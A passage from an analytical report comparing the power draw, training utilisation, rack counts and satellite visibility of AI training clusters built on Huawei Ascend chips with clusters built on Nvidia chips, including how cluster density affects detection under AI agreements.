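| Chip | Format | Chip only | Server or rack | With network | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | FP16 | 1.3–1.6 | | 2.6–3.9 (est.) | Gwennap for chip power |
| H100 | FP16 or FP8 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 1.45 | Gwennap; Power Atlas; Epoch AI's network allowance |
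| H800 | FP16 or FP8 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 1.45 (est.) | Assumes the H100's power |
| H20 | FP16 or FP8 | over 2.3 | | 4.8–7.0 (est.) | Assumes 350 watts a chip |
| H200 | FP16 or FP8 | 0.70 | 1.28 | 1.45 (est.) | Assumes the H100's power |
| Ascend 910, in place of the 910B | FP16 | | 2.2 | 2.5 (est.) | Huawei |
| Ascend 910C (CloudMatrix) | FP16 | | | 1.84 | Tom's Hardware |
| Ascend 950DT, cabinet | FP8 | | 3.4 | | Huawei |
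| Ascend 950DT, server | FP8 | | 4.5 | | Huawei |
| GB200 | FP16 | | | 0.80 | Tom's Hardware |
| GB300 | FP16 | 0.55 | | 0.97 (est.) | Lambda; assumes the GB200's speed |
| Vera Rubin | FP8 | | 0.37 | | NVIDIA; Tom's Hardware |

The row for the original Ascend 910 stands in for the 910B, which has a similar FP16 speed but no dependable system power figure. The 910B's actual value could differ by a few tenths either way. Huawei's *Atlas 900 PoD* page supports the power figure used for the original 910. It lists a maximum of 43 kW for a rack of 64 older Ascends, or 0.67 kW per chip, which is close to the server's 0.7 kW.

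The GB300 looks slightly worse than the GB200 because the table compares them at FP16, while Nvidia's main change was to speed up FP4. By TPP, the score used in the export rules, a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, and its chip-only power falls to about 0.41 kW per H100-equivalent. A developer gets this lower power per H100-equivalent only for work it can do in FP4.

Surprisingly, Huawei's newest chip, the 950DT, needs more power per H100-equivalent than the 910C it replaces. Measured at FP16, the 950DT cabinet needs 3.2 kW per H100-equivalent, about 70% more than the CloudMatrix. Part of this gap may be an artefact, since the cabinet's 100 kW looks like a rounded maximum and the CloudMatrix's 559 kW is an analyst's estimate of the whole system. The 950DT still compares poorly with the H100 when both are judged by the published maximums for their eight-chip servers. The Huawei server draws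 42% more power for 41% of the FP8 compute, so it needs 3.5 times as much power for the same compute.

The chips in these products are also slower than the round figure of 10¹⁵ FP8 operations a second that analysts use for the 950. The cabinet's chips each perform about 0.92 × 10¹⁵ and the server's about 0.80 × 10¹⁵. Matching 100,000 H100s at FP8 would therefore take about 215,000 of the cabinet's chips or 246,000 of the server's, rather than the 200,000 or so implied by the round figure.

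### The choice of reference chip

For the same rated compute, Huawei's 910C uses 2.3 times as much power as the GB200 and 1.4 times as much as an H100 server without its network. Because the 910C's CloudMatrix figure includes networking, the fairer comparison is with the H100's 1.45 kW, which also includes it. That ratio is about 1.3.

The number format affects the power ratios as much as the choice of reference chip does. The H100 and GB200 double their speed in FP8, a format the 910C doesn't support. Compared with an Nvidia cluster training in FP8, the 910C therefore needs 3.7 kW per H100-equivalent, and every ratio doubles.

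| Reference chip | 910C power ratio, both in FP16 | 910C power ratio, reference in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| GB200 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Vera Rubin | not comparable | 9–10 |

Epoch AI believes that most of the largest runs now use FP8, so the right-hand column is more relevant to frontier training than the familiar 2.3 figure. At FP8, the new 950DT cabinet needs 3.4 kW per H100-equivalent, slightly less than the CloudMatrix's 3.7 kW, but at FP16 it needs much more than the CloudMatrix.

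The table has no FP16 figure for Rubin because Rubin's gains are mostly in shorter formats. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, reports that the part of the chip that multiplies matrices does twice as many FP8 and FP4 operations per clock cycle as Blackwell's. By the usual H100-equivalent, which divides each chip's speed by the H100's in whichever format that chip supports, the 910C needs 4.9 times as much electricity as Rubin for the same rated compute, or 4.3 times as much if Epoch AI's network allowance is also applied to Rubin.

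Epoch AI quotes Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, but that figure applies only to running a finished model at very high speed. Multiplying it by the 2.3-fold power gap between the GB200 and the CloudMatrix gives a ratio of about 12 between Rubin and the CloudMatrix, which is therefore not a comparison at the same rated compute.

The measurements come from CoreWeave, a cloud company that ran the DeepSeek R1 model on an early Rubin rack. It fed the model 8,000 tokens at a time, had it write 1,000 in reply, and counted the output tokens per second for each megawatt. Ibarra and colleagues, who did not verify the results independently, compared them with their own Blackwell tests from July 2026:

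- Up to 100 tokens a second for each user, Rubin produced nearly twice as much per megawatt as the GB300.
- Around 200 tokens a second, it produced about four times as much.
- The 5.4 appears at 300 tokens a second, a speed the GB300 could barely reach and the GB200 could not reach at all.

To answer quickly, a chip must serve few users at a time, and it then spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Rubin shortens that wait because it has 2.8 times the memory bandwidth of the later Blackwell chips. Training processes large batches of data together, so it depends more on arithmetic and gains less from the extra bandwidth.

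Nvidia also advertises ten times the throughput per megawatt on the CoreWeave test, but Ibarra and colleagues found that this compares Rubin with Blackwell results from 2025, which used software a year out of date. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims as much as thirty times the work per watt for AI agents, which process far longer texts.

For training, *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, reports Nvidia's claim that a Rubin system is 3.5 times as fast as a Blackwell system in the company's FP4 format. A Rubin rack draws about 1.6 times as much power as a GB200 rack, so the gain per megawatt is about 2.2. The FP8 ratings give a gain of 2.1. The post's own guess for most workloads is lower, at 1.5 to 2 times the speed of a GB300 rack. A reasonable upper estimate for training is therefore a factor of about two per megawatt, rather than 5.4.

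The ratio also depends on which resource limits the work. The CloudMatrix needs 1.8 times as much power as the GB200 per unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.1 times as much per unit of memory capacity. Huawei's disadvantage is therefore smaller for generating synthetic training data, which depends more on memory, than for the training run itself.

### Two training runs

The calculations cover a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the computation for Llama 3.1 405B, and one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. They assume that both runs last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, and that every chip reaches 35% utilisation. Assuming equal utilisation favours the restricted chips.

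In FP16, one H100 completes

> 0.989 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.0 × 10²¹ operations

in that time. The small run therefore needs about 3,340 H100-equivalents and the large one about 167,000. The large figure is twice the 81,000 in the earlier Grok-sized example mainly because that example used FP8. The next table gives IT power. For the 950DT it leaves out the network between cabinets.

| Hardware | Chips, 10²⁵ FLOP | MW | Chips, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | MW in FP16 | MW in FP8 where possible |
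|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 66,000 | 133 | 67 |
| H100 | 3,340 | 4.9 | 167,000 | 243 | 121 |
| Ascend 910C | 4,240 | 6.2 | 212,000 | 308 | 308 |
| Ascend 950DT (cabinet) | 6,800 | 11 | 340,000 | 532 | 281 |
| A100 (est.) | 10,600 | 9–13 | 530,000 | 440–650 | 440–650 |
| H20 (est.) | 22,300 | 16–24 | 1.1 million | 810–1,180 | 405–590 |

At the smaller size, the differences are proportionally large but only a few megawatts to tens of megawatts. Using a CloudMatrix instead of GB200s adds 3.5 MW, and even the H20 cluster needs less than 25 MW. At the larger size, the same substitution adds 175 MW in FP16, or 241 MW if the Nvidia cluster can use FP8.

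The H20 is the least efficient choice in FP16. A Grok-sized run in FP16 would take about 1.1 million H20s, most of the 1.3 million that the three large Chinese buyers had ordered by early 2025. In FP8 it would take about 560,000. An A100 cluster would need less power than an H20 cluster running in FP16, but it would require half a million chips that developers in China can no longer legally buy.

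These figures assume that every chip draws its rated maximum. Real clusters usually draw less, and Nvidia sells software that moves unused power from one rack to another. If all the systems fall short of their maximums by the same proportion, total power falls but the ratios stay the same. Cooling and conversion losses increase the power needed. With a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.4 for these losses, the facility housing the 308 MW Huawei cluster would need 370 to 430 MW, and the one housing the 133 MW Nvidia cluster would need 160 to 190 MW.

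The price of electricity will not stop a Chinese developer from building the larger cluster. Tom's Hardware reports that electricity in some regions of mainland China had fallen to $56 per megawatt-hour by 2025. At that price, the extra 175 MW would cost about $24 million over the 100 days, excluding cooling. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000. At a similar price, 212,000 chips would cost over $4 billion, so the extra electricity would cost less than 1% as much as the chips.

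## How much of the rated compute a training run gets

The power ratios so far assume that Ascend and Nvidia chips do useful work at the same share of their rated speed. If a 910C cluster reached half the utilisation of a GB200 cluster, the power ratio would rise from 2.3 to 4.6. Since 2025, Huawei and other Chinese developers have published enough training results for a rough estimate of the gap in utilisation, though their counting methods can give results that differ by nearly a factor of two.

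### What counts as utilisation

Most developers report a figure known as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula:

> MFU = (tokens processed per second × operations per token) ÷ rated operations per second

Developers disagree about the number of operations per token. The simplest rule is six for each parameter in use. The guide adds a term for attention, the part of a model that compares each token with others in the text. This term grows with the length of the text. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes a training system for Ascend chips, counts attention only between a token and those before it, which halves the term. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves attention out and estimates that this omits about 2% of the total in its case.

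Developers also choose which rated speed to use when calculating utilization. A run that reaches 40% of an Nvidia chip's FP16 rating reaches 20% of its FP8 rating.

MFU also depends on which hours the developer includes. Beam's developers measured 21% on Nvidia B300s while training ran steadily, and 18% once they included the slow warm-up after each restart. Neither figure covers time when the run had stopped altogether. The chip-count formula needs an average over the whole schedule, so utilisation splits into two parts:

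> Utilisation = MFU × share of time the run makes progress

### Where the time goes

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split individual matrix calculations among a few chips, assign successive layers to different groups of chips, and run many copies of this arrangement on different texts. The chips must exchange results, which causes delays.

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, measures these delays on Ascend 910Cs. When the team trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, communication initially took 52.2% of the chips' working time. Almost half of this came from splitting matrices and combining results between copies, and more than a third from passing data between layers. If half of the communication ran at the same time as arithmetic, each step would take 26% less time and the same job would need 26% fewer chips.

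Splitting a model by layers also leaves chips idle at the start and end of each step, as on an assembly line that has to fill and then empty. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, gives the idle share for a line with *p* stages that processes *n* pieces of work:

> Idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With 8 stages and 16 pieces, the idle share is 7/23, or about 30%. Huawei's engineers interleaved six smaller sets of layers on each chip, which effectively multiplied the number of pieces by six and cut the idle share to 7/103, or 6.8%. A developer that uses more chips usually has to spread the same batch of text more thinly, so *n* falls and the idle share rises. A developer using weak chips therefore needs more of them to make up for both their lower speed and the extra idle time.

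Slow memory would lower MFU, as slow links do, but by SemiAnalysis's figures Huawei's pod has about 1.3 times as much memory bandwidth per unit of rated compute as Nvidia's GB200 rack. The 950PR has slower memory, so its MFU is more likely to be reduced. The 910C is limited more by memory capacity than by bandwidth, because training software treats its two dies as separate processors with 64 GB each. The Shenzhen team's model barely fit in memory, and the usual remedy was to split each matrix among four processors, which adds communication.

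Failures reduce the share of time a run spends making progress. As an illustration, suppose each chip fails once in ten years and each failure stops the whole cluster for 15 minutes. A cluster of 10,000 chips then has about three failures a day and loses 3% of its time, while one of 50,000 has about 14 and loses 14%. Good engineering can keep the loss far lower. Meituan, a Chinese food delivery company that also develops AI models, reported in its *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) that a 30-day run was available 98.48% of the time without anyone stepping in to fix faults.

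Much of the remaining difference is software. Nvidia's programming tools, CUDA, have been widely used for nearly two decades, and engineers have many fast public routines to draw on. The Shenzhen team found that with Huawei's equivalent, CANN, ordinary matrix multiplication kept the 910C's arithmetic units more than 85% busy. But the routine that computes corrections for DeepSeek's newer form of attention took 17% of all calculation time and left those units mostly idle while it moved data. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 small programs, many of which did little except copy or convert numbers.

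The team rewrote the slowest routines, merged many of the small ones and changed how work was split between chips. MFU rose from 11.67% to 34.22% on the same hardware. Under the chip-count formula, that increase reduces the required cluster from 3,000 chips to about 1,000. The quality of a restricted actor's engineers can therefore matter more than a one-generation gap in chips.

### Measured training on Ascend

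Huawei's Pangu team has published the most complete results, for a model with 135 billion parameters and for *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), which has 718 billion. The larger one is a mixture of experts (MoE), which passes each token through only a few of its many sub-networks and so uses a small part of its parameters at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The table covers pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, the shorter stage that then refines it.

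| Run | Parameters (in use per token) | Ascend processors | Stage | Reported MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra* | 135 billion (all) | 8,192 | Pre-training | 43%, later over 52% |
| *Pangu Ultra MoE* | 718 billion (39 billion) | about 6,000 | Pre-training | 30.0% |
| *SLAI T-Rex* | 1.6 trillion | at least 1,000 chips | Post-training | 11.67%, later 34.22% |

The Pangu Ultra result is the best published for Ascend. By the six-operations rule, the run took about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the smaller of the two example runs in the previous section. Each processor had 64 GB of memory, which matches the 910B. *HyperParallel-FSDP* derives a rated speed of 353 trillion operations a second for one Ascend processor. At 52% of that speed, 8,192 processors would have needed about 82 days and drawn roughly 6.5 MW, assuming 0.8 kW each with networking.

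MoE models are harder to train efficiently because each token has to travel to whichever chips hold its experts. Huawei began with an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 accelerators and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. The largest single gain came from fixing a delay in the CPUs, which had been handing out work too slowly to keep the accelerators supplied. Huawei also simulated about 10,000 model designs to find one that suited the hardware. Among the best eight, one with 61 layers trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66.

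The 30.0% is hard to reconcile with the speed Huawei reports for the same run, 1.46 million tokens a second. At six operations per token for each of the 39 billion parameters in use, that is 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 57 trillion for each processor. A processor rated at 353 trillion would be running at 16%. Versions of the 910B are rated between about 300 and 400 trillion, so the range is 14–19%. Huawei probably got 30.0% by also counting all the operations in attention and in an extra layer that predicts more than one token ahead. Either count is legitimate, but an analyst who works out a run's total FLOP with the six-operations rule should use 16% to get the number of chips.

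*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei's report on a smaller model, attributes a 35% increase in MFU to further tuning. The increase is relative to an earlier setup, so the run did not necessarily reach 35% of rated compute.

### Claims about post-training DeepSeek V4 Pro

News of the Shenzhen project appeared in June 2026, before the technical report. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* reported an MFU above 30% on a single pod of 384 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* cites a Shenzhen city government statement that the cluster had at least 1,000 chips. The larger number is more credible, because the pod's name contains the number 384, which could easily have been mistaken for the number of chips used.

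The Shenzhen team's 34% comes from post-training a model that DeepSeek had already trained. Post-training usually makes poor use of chips. *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports an average of 21% in pre-training on Nvidia A100s and well below 10% in post-training, much of which consists of generating text and waiting for other processes. But every step of the Shenzhen team's post-training updated all the parameters from prepared text, as in pre-training, so the 34% is good evidence for how fast 910Cs can train a very large MoE model. The project was too small to test whether a cluster of tens of thousands of chips could hold that speed for months.

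### Meituan's 50,000 accelerators

Meituan's LongCat-2.0, released in mid-2026, had the largest pre-training run anyone has claimed for Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that Meituan says it trained and ran the model entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese-made processors. Unlike the Shenzhen team, Meituan trained its model from scratch, on more than 35 trillion tokens.

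Meituan's technical post is less specific about the chips than the news coverage. According to eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0*, the post describes "over 50K AI ASICs" (chips built for one purpose) but never names a manufacturer or uses the word "domestic". The post gives no MFU, but it puts memory per device significantly below the 80 GB of an Nvidia H800.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, concludes that Meituan probably used the 910B because he takes the memory remark to rule out the 910C. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* reports that others infer the 910C, because each of its dies has 64 GB of memory. The remark doesn't settle which chip Meituan used, since the Shenzhen team also describes a 910C processor as having 64 GB. If Meituan counts each die as an accelerator, its 50,000 accelerators could be 25,000 910Cs.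 Both chips imply nearly the same IT power, 37 to 40 MW.

Cunningham estimates that the run used 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP and took about 33 days. He assumes that MFU was 30%, from Huawei's MoE result, and that the cluster made progress between 40% and 75% of the time. But his FLOP total comes from the six-operations rule, under which Huawei's processors reached an MFU of about 16%. At 16%, the run would have taken about 41 days without interruptions, and about two months with the downtime his estimate implies.

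An early version of Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, says the training run took "millions of accelerator-hours". A 910B would need about eight million hours to do 10²⁵ operations at its full rated speed, so the true figure must be in the tens of millions. The claim is plausible on these numbers, and Meituan reports that the run never had to return to an earlier saved state. But nobody outside the company has confirmed the hardware or the cluster size, and no one can calculate the run's utilisation without knowing how long it actually took.

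### What DeepSeek has trained on Ascend

DeepSeek reportedly had less success than Huawei in training on Ascend chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train its next model on them, with encouragement from the authorities. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia for training while using Ascend for inference. Because the report relies on anonymous sources and gives no cluster size or cause, it can't be used to estimate how much of the rated compute a run gets. About three months earlier, Huawei had published Pangu results on thousands of the same chips. If both accounts are correct, Huawei's own engineers could probably complete training runs on Ascend chips in 2025 that a very capable customer could not.

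DeepSeek had adapted V4 to Ascend chips by the time it released a preview of the model in April 2026. Cunningham notes that Reuters later reported that some of V4's training used Ascend chips, without establishing which stage.

In July a transcript leaked of remarks to investors attributed to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It puts DeepSeek's allocation at about 16,000 Huawei Ascend accelerators and equates them to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds that ratio reasonable for running models and for much of post-training. He finds no evidence in the transcript that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei hardware, and believes that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs. For pre-training, he estimates that one GB300, a Blackwell chip, delivers as much as eight to ten Ascends, about twice the gap in the transcript.

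### Nvidia clusters and the H800

Some Nvidia users report getting no more of their chips' rated compute than Huawei does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends a target above 40%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, on up to 16,000 H100s, and ByteDance has reported 55% for a dense model on about 12,000 Nvidia GPUs. Huawei's 52% for Pangu Ultra is between Meta's and ByteDance's figures. The 21% in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, counted by the six-operations rule, is for a newer Nvidia chip and a model that uses only part of its parameters at a time.

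DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model trained on H800s in late 2024, is the best comparison for Pangu Ultra MoE because the two are almost the same size. DeepSeek arranged the work to send less data over the H800's slower links. It divided the model by layers and experts rather than splitting individual matrices across chips, the method that loads those links most. It restricted each token to experts on a few servers. It also wrote a scheduler, DualPipe, that runs two streams of work in opposite directions, so one calculates while the other communicates.

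DeepSeek trained its model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.66 million H800-hours. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 35% of its FP16 rating. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, using Meta's figure of 30.8 million H100-hours, also gives 35%. The match is partly luck, because Llama was a dense model and DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in FP8, which is faster. Even so, the H800's slower links seem to have added little or nothing to the size of the cluster DeepSeek needed.

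The same run reached only 17% of the H800's FP8 rating. FP8 speeds up the arithmetic but not the links between chips, so a run that moves to FP8 needs more than half the chips it needed before. The FP8 power ratios in the previous section therefore overstate Huawei's disadvantage unless the comparison assumes a correspondingly lower utilisation for Nvidia chips.

Huawei's users cannot simply copy DeepSeek's methods. One of them, DualPipe, keeps two sections of the model in each chip's memory. DeepSeek's H800 chips have 80 GB each, but the Shenzhen team rejected DualPipe because it would not fit into the 64 GB on a Huawei chip.

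Comparing token rates does not depend on how MFU is defined. DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540 tokens a second, and Huawei's Ascend processors about 240. After an allowance for the slightly larger Huawei model, one H800 did the work of six Ascends. Each H800 draws about 1.45 kW with its share of the server and network, against roughly 0.8 kW for each Ascend, so Huawei's run used about 3.3 times as much power for the same amount of training.

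### The overall power ratio

Three cases combine the rated ratio for the 910C with different assumptions about utilisation. All the utilisation figures use FP16 ratings. DeepSeek's 35% already includes the benefit of FP8, so applying the doubled FP8 ratio as well would count it twice.

| Case | Assumption | Utilisation, Nvidia ÷ Ascend | Power ratio to H100 | Power ratio to GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
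| Low | Dense model: 55% on Nvidia, 52% on Ascend | 1.06 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| Central | MoE model: 28% on Nvidia, 16% on Ascend | 1.75 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| High | MoE model: 35% on Nvidia, 16% on Ascend, which also loses a quarter of its time | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

The central case assumes that Nvidia chips reach 28% utilisation, the midpoint between Beam's 21% and DeepSeek's 35%, and that the 910C matches the utilisation of the processors in Huawei's MoE run. The quarter lost to downtime in the high case is the low end of Cunningham's range. Cunningham also estimates that a GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends. A GB300 draws about 1.7 times as much power as a 910C, so the Ascends would draw about 5 to 6 times as much power for the same work, which is between the central and high cases.

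The central figure may already be too high for a skilled developer. It is based on Ascend software from the spring of 2025, and a year later the Shenzhen team nearly tripled its speed by tuning. If Ascend clusters caught up with Nvidia's on MoE models, the ratio to the GB200 would fall back to 2.3. No one has published a large run on the 950DT, whose FP8 mode could help but whose software is newer still.

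In the earlier example of a run the size of Grok 4's, a GB200 cluster needed 133 MW in FP16. A 910C cluster would need about 320 MW in the low case, 530 MW in the central case and 890 MW in the high case. For the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which needed 2.7 MW of GB200s, a 910C cluster would need about 7, 11 and 18 MW in the same three cases.

The low case also offers less of an advantage than its ratio suggests, because it applies to dense models. Pangu Ultra, a dense model, took about three times as many operations to train as DeepSeek-V3, an MoE model, and in Huawei's own tests each scored higher than the other on some benchmarks. A developer that picks a dense model because it suits Ascend chips gets a better power ratio but needs a cluster about as large as a comparable MoE model would have required.

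## Racks, floor area and cooling equipment

For the same rated compute, Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 9.6 times as many racks as Nvidia's current GB200 system but only 2.3 times as much power. One CloudMatrix has 1.7 times the rated compute of a GB200 system and fills 16 racks instead of one.

The average CloudMatrix rack draws about 35 kW, a quarter of the Nvidia rack's 145 kW. Four of the 16 racks hold only network switches. The other 12 hold four servers each, with eight chips to a server, according to *StrataCL* (2026), a paper on the system's communication software. Even if the switch racks drew no power, the compute racks would average only about 47 kW each. Each rack is therefore easier to cool than Nvidia's, but the system as a whole produces more heat, and heise online comments that its high power use makes it harder to cool.

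Nvidia packs its chips tightly because its copper links have to be short. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by a senior Huawei executive, puts the limit at two cabinets. Huawei's optical links reach more than 200 metres, so its engineers can spread a machine across a room and largely choose how much floor it covers.

The gap in rack count is much smaller between Huawei's system and Nvidia's older H100. If a rack holds four H100 servers, it has 32 accelerators and draws about 41 kW, much like a CloudMatrix compute rack. Matching the CloudMatrix takes about 9.5 of these racks, plus some for the network, so Huawei needs at most 1.7 times as many racks. Most of the ninefold gap with Nvidia's newer system comes from how tightly Nvidia packed it.

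### The Atlas 950

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, uses the Ascend 950DT. According to Xu, the full version has 8,192 chips in 160 cabinets, 128 for computing and 32 for communications, and takes up 1,000 square metres. Its rated compute is 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at FP8.

A GB200 rack performs 360 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at FP8. This is a quarter of the FP4 figure on Nvidia's data sheet, which also assumes that the chips can skip zeros. The Atlas 950 therefore matches about 22 GB200 racks. Leaving in the assumption about zeros would wrongly halve this to 11.

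Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* gives a slightly lower speed, at which 128 compute cabinets match 21 Nvidia racks. The table uses this speed for the Atlas 950 because the power figure of about 100 kW is for the same cabinet.

| Huawei system | Nvidia system | Nvidia racks for equal rated compute | Huawei racks per Nvidia rack | Power ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix, 16 racks | H100, four servers to a rack | 9.5, without network racks | up to 1.7 | 1.3 |
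| CloudMatrix, 16 racks | GB200 | 1.7 | 9.6 | 2.3 |
| Atlas 950, 160 cabinets | GB200 | 21 | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Atlas 950, 160 cabinets | Vera Rubin | 6.3 | 26 | 9 |

The first two rows compare 16-bit speeds, and the last two compare FP8 speeds. The power ratios for the Atlas 950 exclude its 32 communications cabinets, so the true ratios are somewhat higher.

An Atlas 950 compute cabinet gives off about 100 kW of heat, nearly three times as much as the average CloudMatrix rack, and Huawei cools it mostly with liquid. Huawei's systems therefore don't all have racks as cool as the CloudMatrix's. The Atlas 950 still occupies 1,000 square metres. A compute cabinet is 0.6 metres wide and 1.4 metres deep, so the system's 160 cabinets would cover about 134 square metres if they were all that size. The other 87% of the floor area is aisles and other space.

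Floor area is not closely proportional to the number of cabinets either. Xu said the Atlas 960, the planned successor to the Atlas 950, would have 220 cabinets in 2,200 square metres. That is 10 square metres per cabinet, up from 6.25 for the Atlas 950. Each cabinet would hold more computing power and may need more room around it for power and cooling equipment.

No one has publicly shown a full-size Atlas 950. The machine displayed at a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026 had 1,024 chips in 16 compute cabinets, according to *华为昇腾950超节点真机亮相WAIC 2026，1024卡集群部署* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技. The product page also gives 1,024 chips as the maximum. A machine of that size matches fewer than three GB200 racks. In September Huawei said that the Ascend 950 SuperPoD had entered large-scale commercial use, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as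 AI computing demand grows* (2026), but Huawei did not give the size of the machines its customers had installed.

All these ratios assume equal utilisation. In the previous section's central case, where the CloudMatrix needs 4.0 times as much power as the GB200, it also needs about 17 times as many racks.

### What an outsider can see

Racks are indoors, so satellite images can't show how many there are. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, lists the outdoor features of data centres. Most of these features scale with the site's power.

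| Part of the site | Appearance from above | What determines its size |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Large, flat, often pale roof | Floor area, including unused space |
| Cooling towers | Clusters with large round fan openings | Heat |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with a grid of small fans | Heat |
| Water-cooled chillers | Usually indoors | Heat |
| Backup generators | Rows of thin rectangles without fans | Power, with exceptions |
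| Substation | Open yard of transformers, or a plain building | Power |

Some of these features are harder to use in China. Epoch AI notes that operators there often put a rectangular building over the substation, although the cables still come out of it. Counting backup generators can also mislead analysts, because the largest AI sites increasingly install far fewer than they would need to cover their peak load. Analysts need images with a resolution finer than 30 centimetres to make out the small fans on a chiller, while 50 centimetres is enough for most of the other features.

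Cooling equipment is the most useful sign of a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, calls it the key feature that separates data centres from other buildings. It can also be visible before a building is finished. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a February 2025 satellite image of a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, where five buildings had chillers in place but no complete roofs. Epoch AI estimates that the first of these buildings began operating in July.

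For a training run the size of Grok 4's, in FP16 and at equal utilisation, the 308 MW cluster of Huawei 910Cs fills about 8,800 racks and the 133 MW cluster of Nvidia GB200s about 920. Epoch AI estimates that each cooling tower at a Google site in Nebraska can remove about 30 MW of heat. Counting only heat from the servers and network, the Huawei cluster would need about eleven such towers and the Nvidia cluster about five. An outside observer would see roughly twice as much cooling equipment at the Huawei cluster, but no sign that it had nearly ten times as many racks.

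The difference is slightly easier to see in the size of the building. At the Atlas 950's spacing of 6.25 square metres a cabinet, the Huawei racks would need about 55,000 square metres and the Nvidia racks about 5,700. But a data centre also needs rooms for electrical and cooling plant, which grow with power, so the whole Huawei building would be between 2.3 and 9.6 times as large as the Nvidia one. A large roof is weak evidence of a data centre, since warehouses have them too. The Federation of American Scientists tells the two apart by their surroundings, and says a building with only trucks and loading areas at its edges is probably a warehouse.

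### Does lower density help to hide a cluster?

Racks that produce less heat let an evader choose from more buildings. A new data centre shows up in satellite images as cleared land, then foundations, then roofs, and an evader can avoid this by moving into an existing building. Huawei's Atlas 850E suits such a move. 凤凰网科技 reports that the air-cooled machine holds up to 96 chips and fits standard cabinets in existing air-cooled rooms, without added liquid cooling.

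An ordinary data centre allows about 10 kW for each rack. A Huawei CloudMatrix has 16 racks but draws 559 kW, so it uses the power and cooling of 56 ordinary racks and leaves about 40 rack positions empty. GB200 racks with the same rated compute would use the power and cooling of 24. In an existing building, power and cooling run out long before floor space does, so the CloudMatrix takes up 2.3 times as much of the building as the GB200 racks, although it has 9.6 times as many racks.

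According to Huawei's specifications, an air-cooled server with eight 950DTs needs about a third more power than the liquid-cooled cabinet for the same FP8 compute. If an evader chooses air cooling to avoid building work, its cluster will therefore give off about a third more heat for the same training run.

The trade is attractive for small clusters. Xu said that by September 2025 Huawei had installed more than 300 of the 384-chip pods for over 20 customers. That averages about 15 pods per customer, or 240 racks drawing about 8 MW if every pod was full. A cluster of this size fits in a building designed for about 800 ordinary racks. In the central case, it could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about 140 days, while training it in 100 days would take about 11 MW.

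Some data centres also have cooling equipment that is hard to see from outside. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious external fans, yet one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, the company's own accelerators. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as racks draw more power. A developer with lower-power racks can use it for longer, but the Atlas 950's racks are nearly as dense as Nvidia's, so a developer that buys it loses much of this advantage.

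At the size of Grok 4's run, the extra heat outweighs the wider choice of buildings. The Huawei cluster needs 530 MW in the central case, so an evader using existing buildings that could each supply 20 MW would need 27 of them, compared with seven for an equivalent GB200 cluster. Each site would have its own power connection and cooling equipment, and the evader would have to link the sites. A single new complex would need about four times as much outdoor cooling as the Nvidia version. Lower density therefore helps to disguise a cluster of around ten megawatts but does little to disguise one of several hundred.

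### What a very large building can hold

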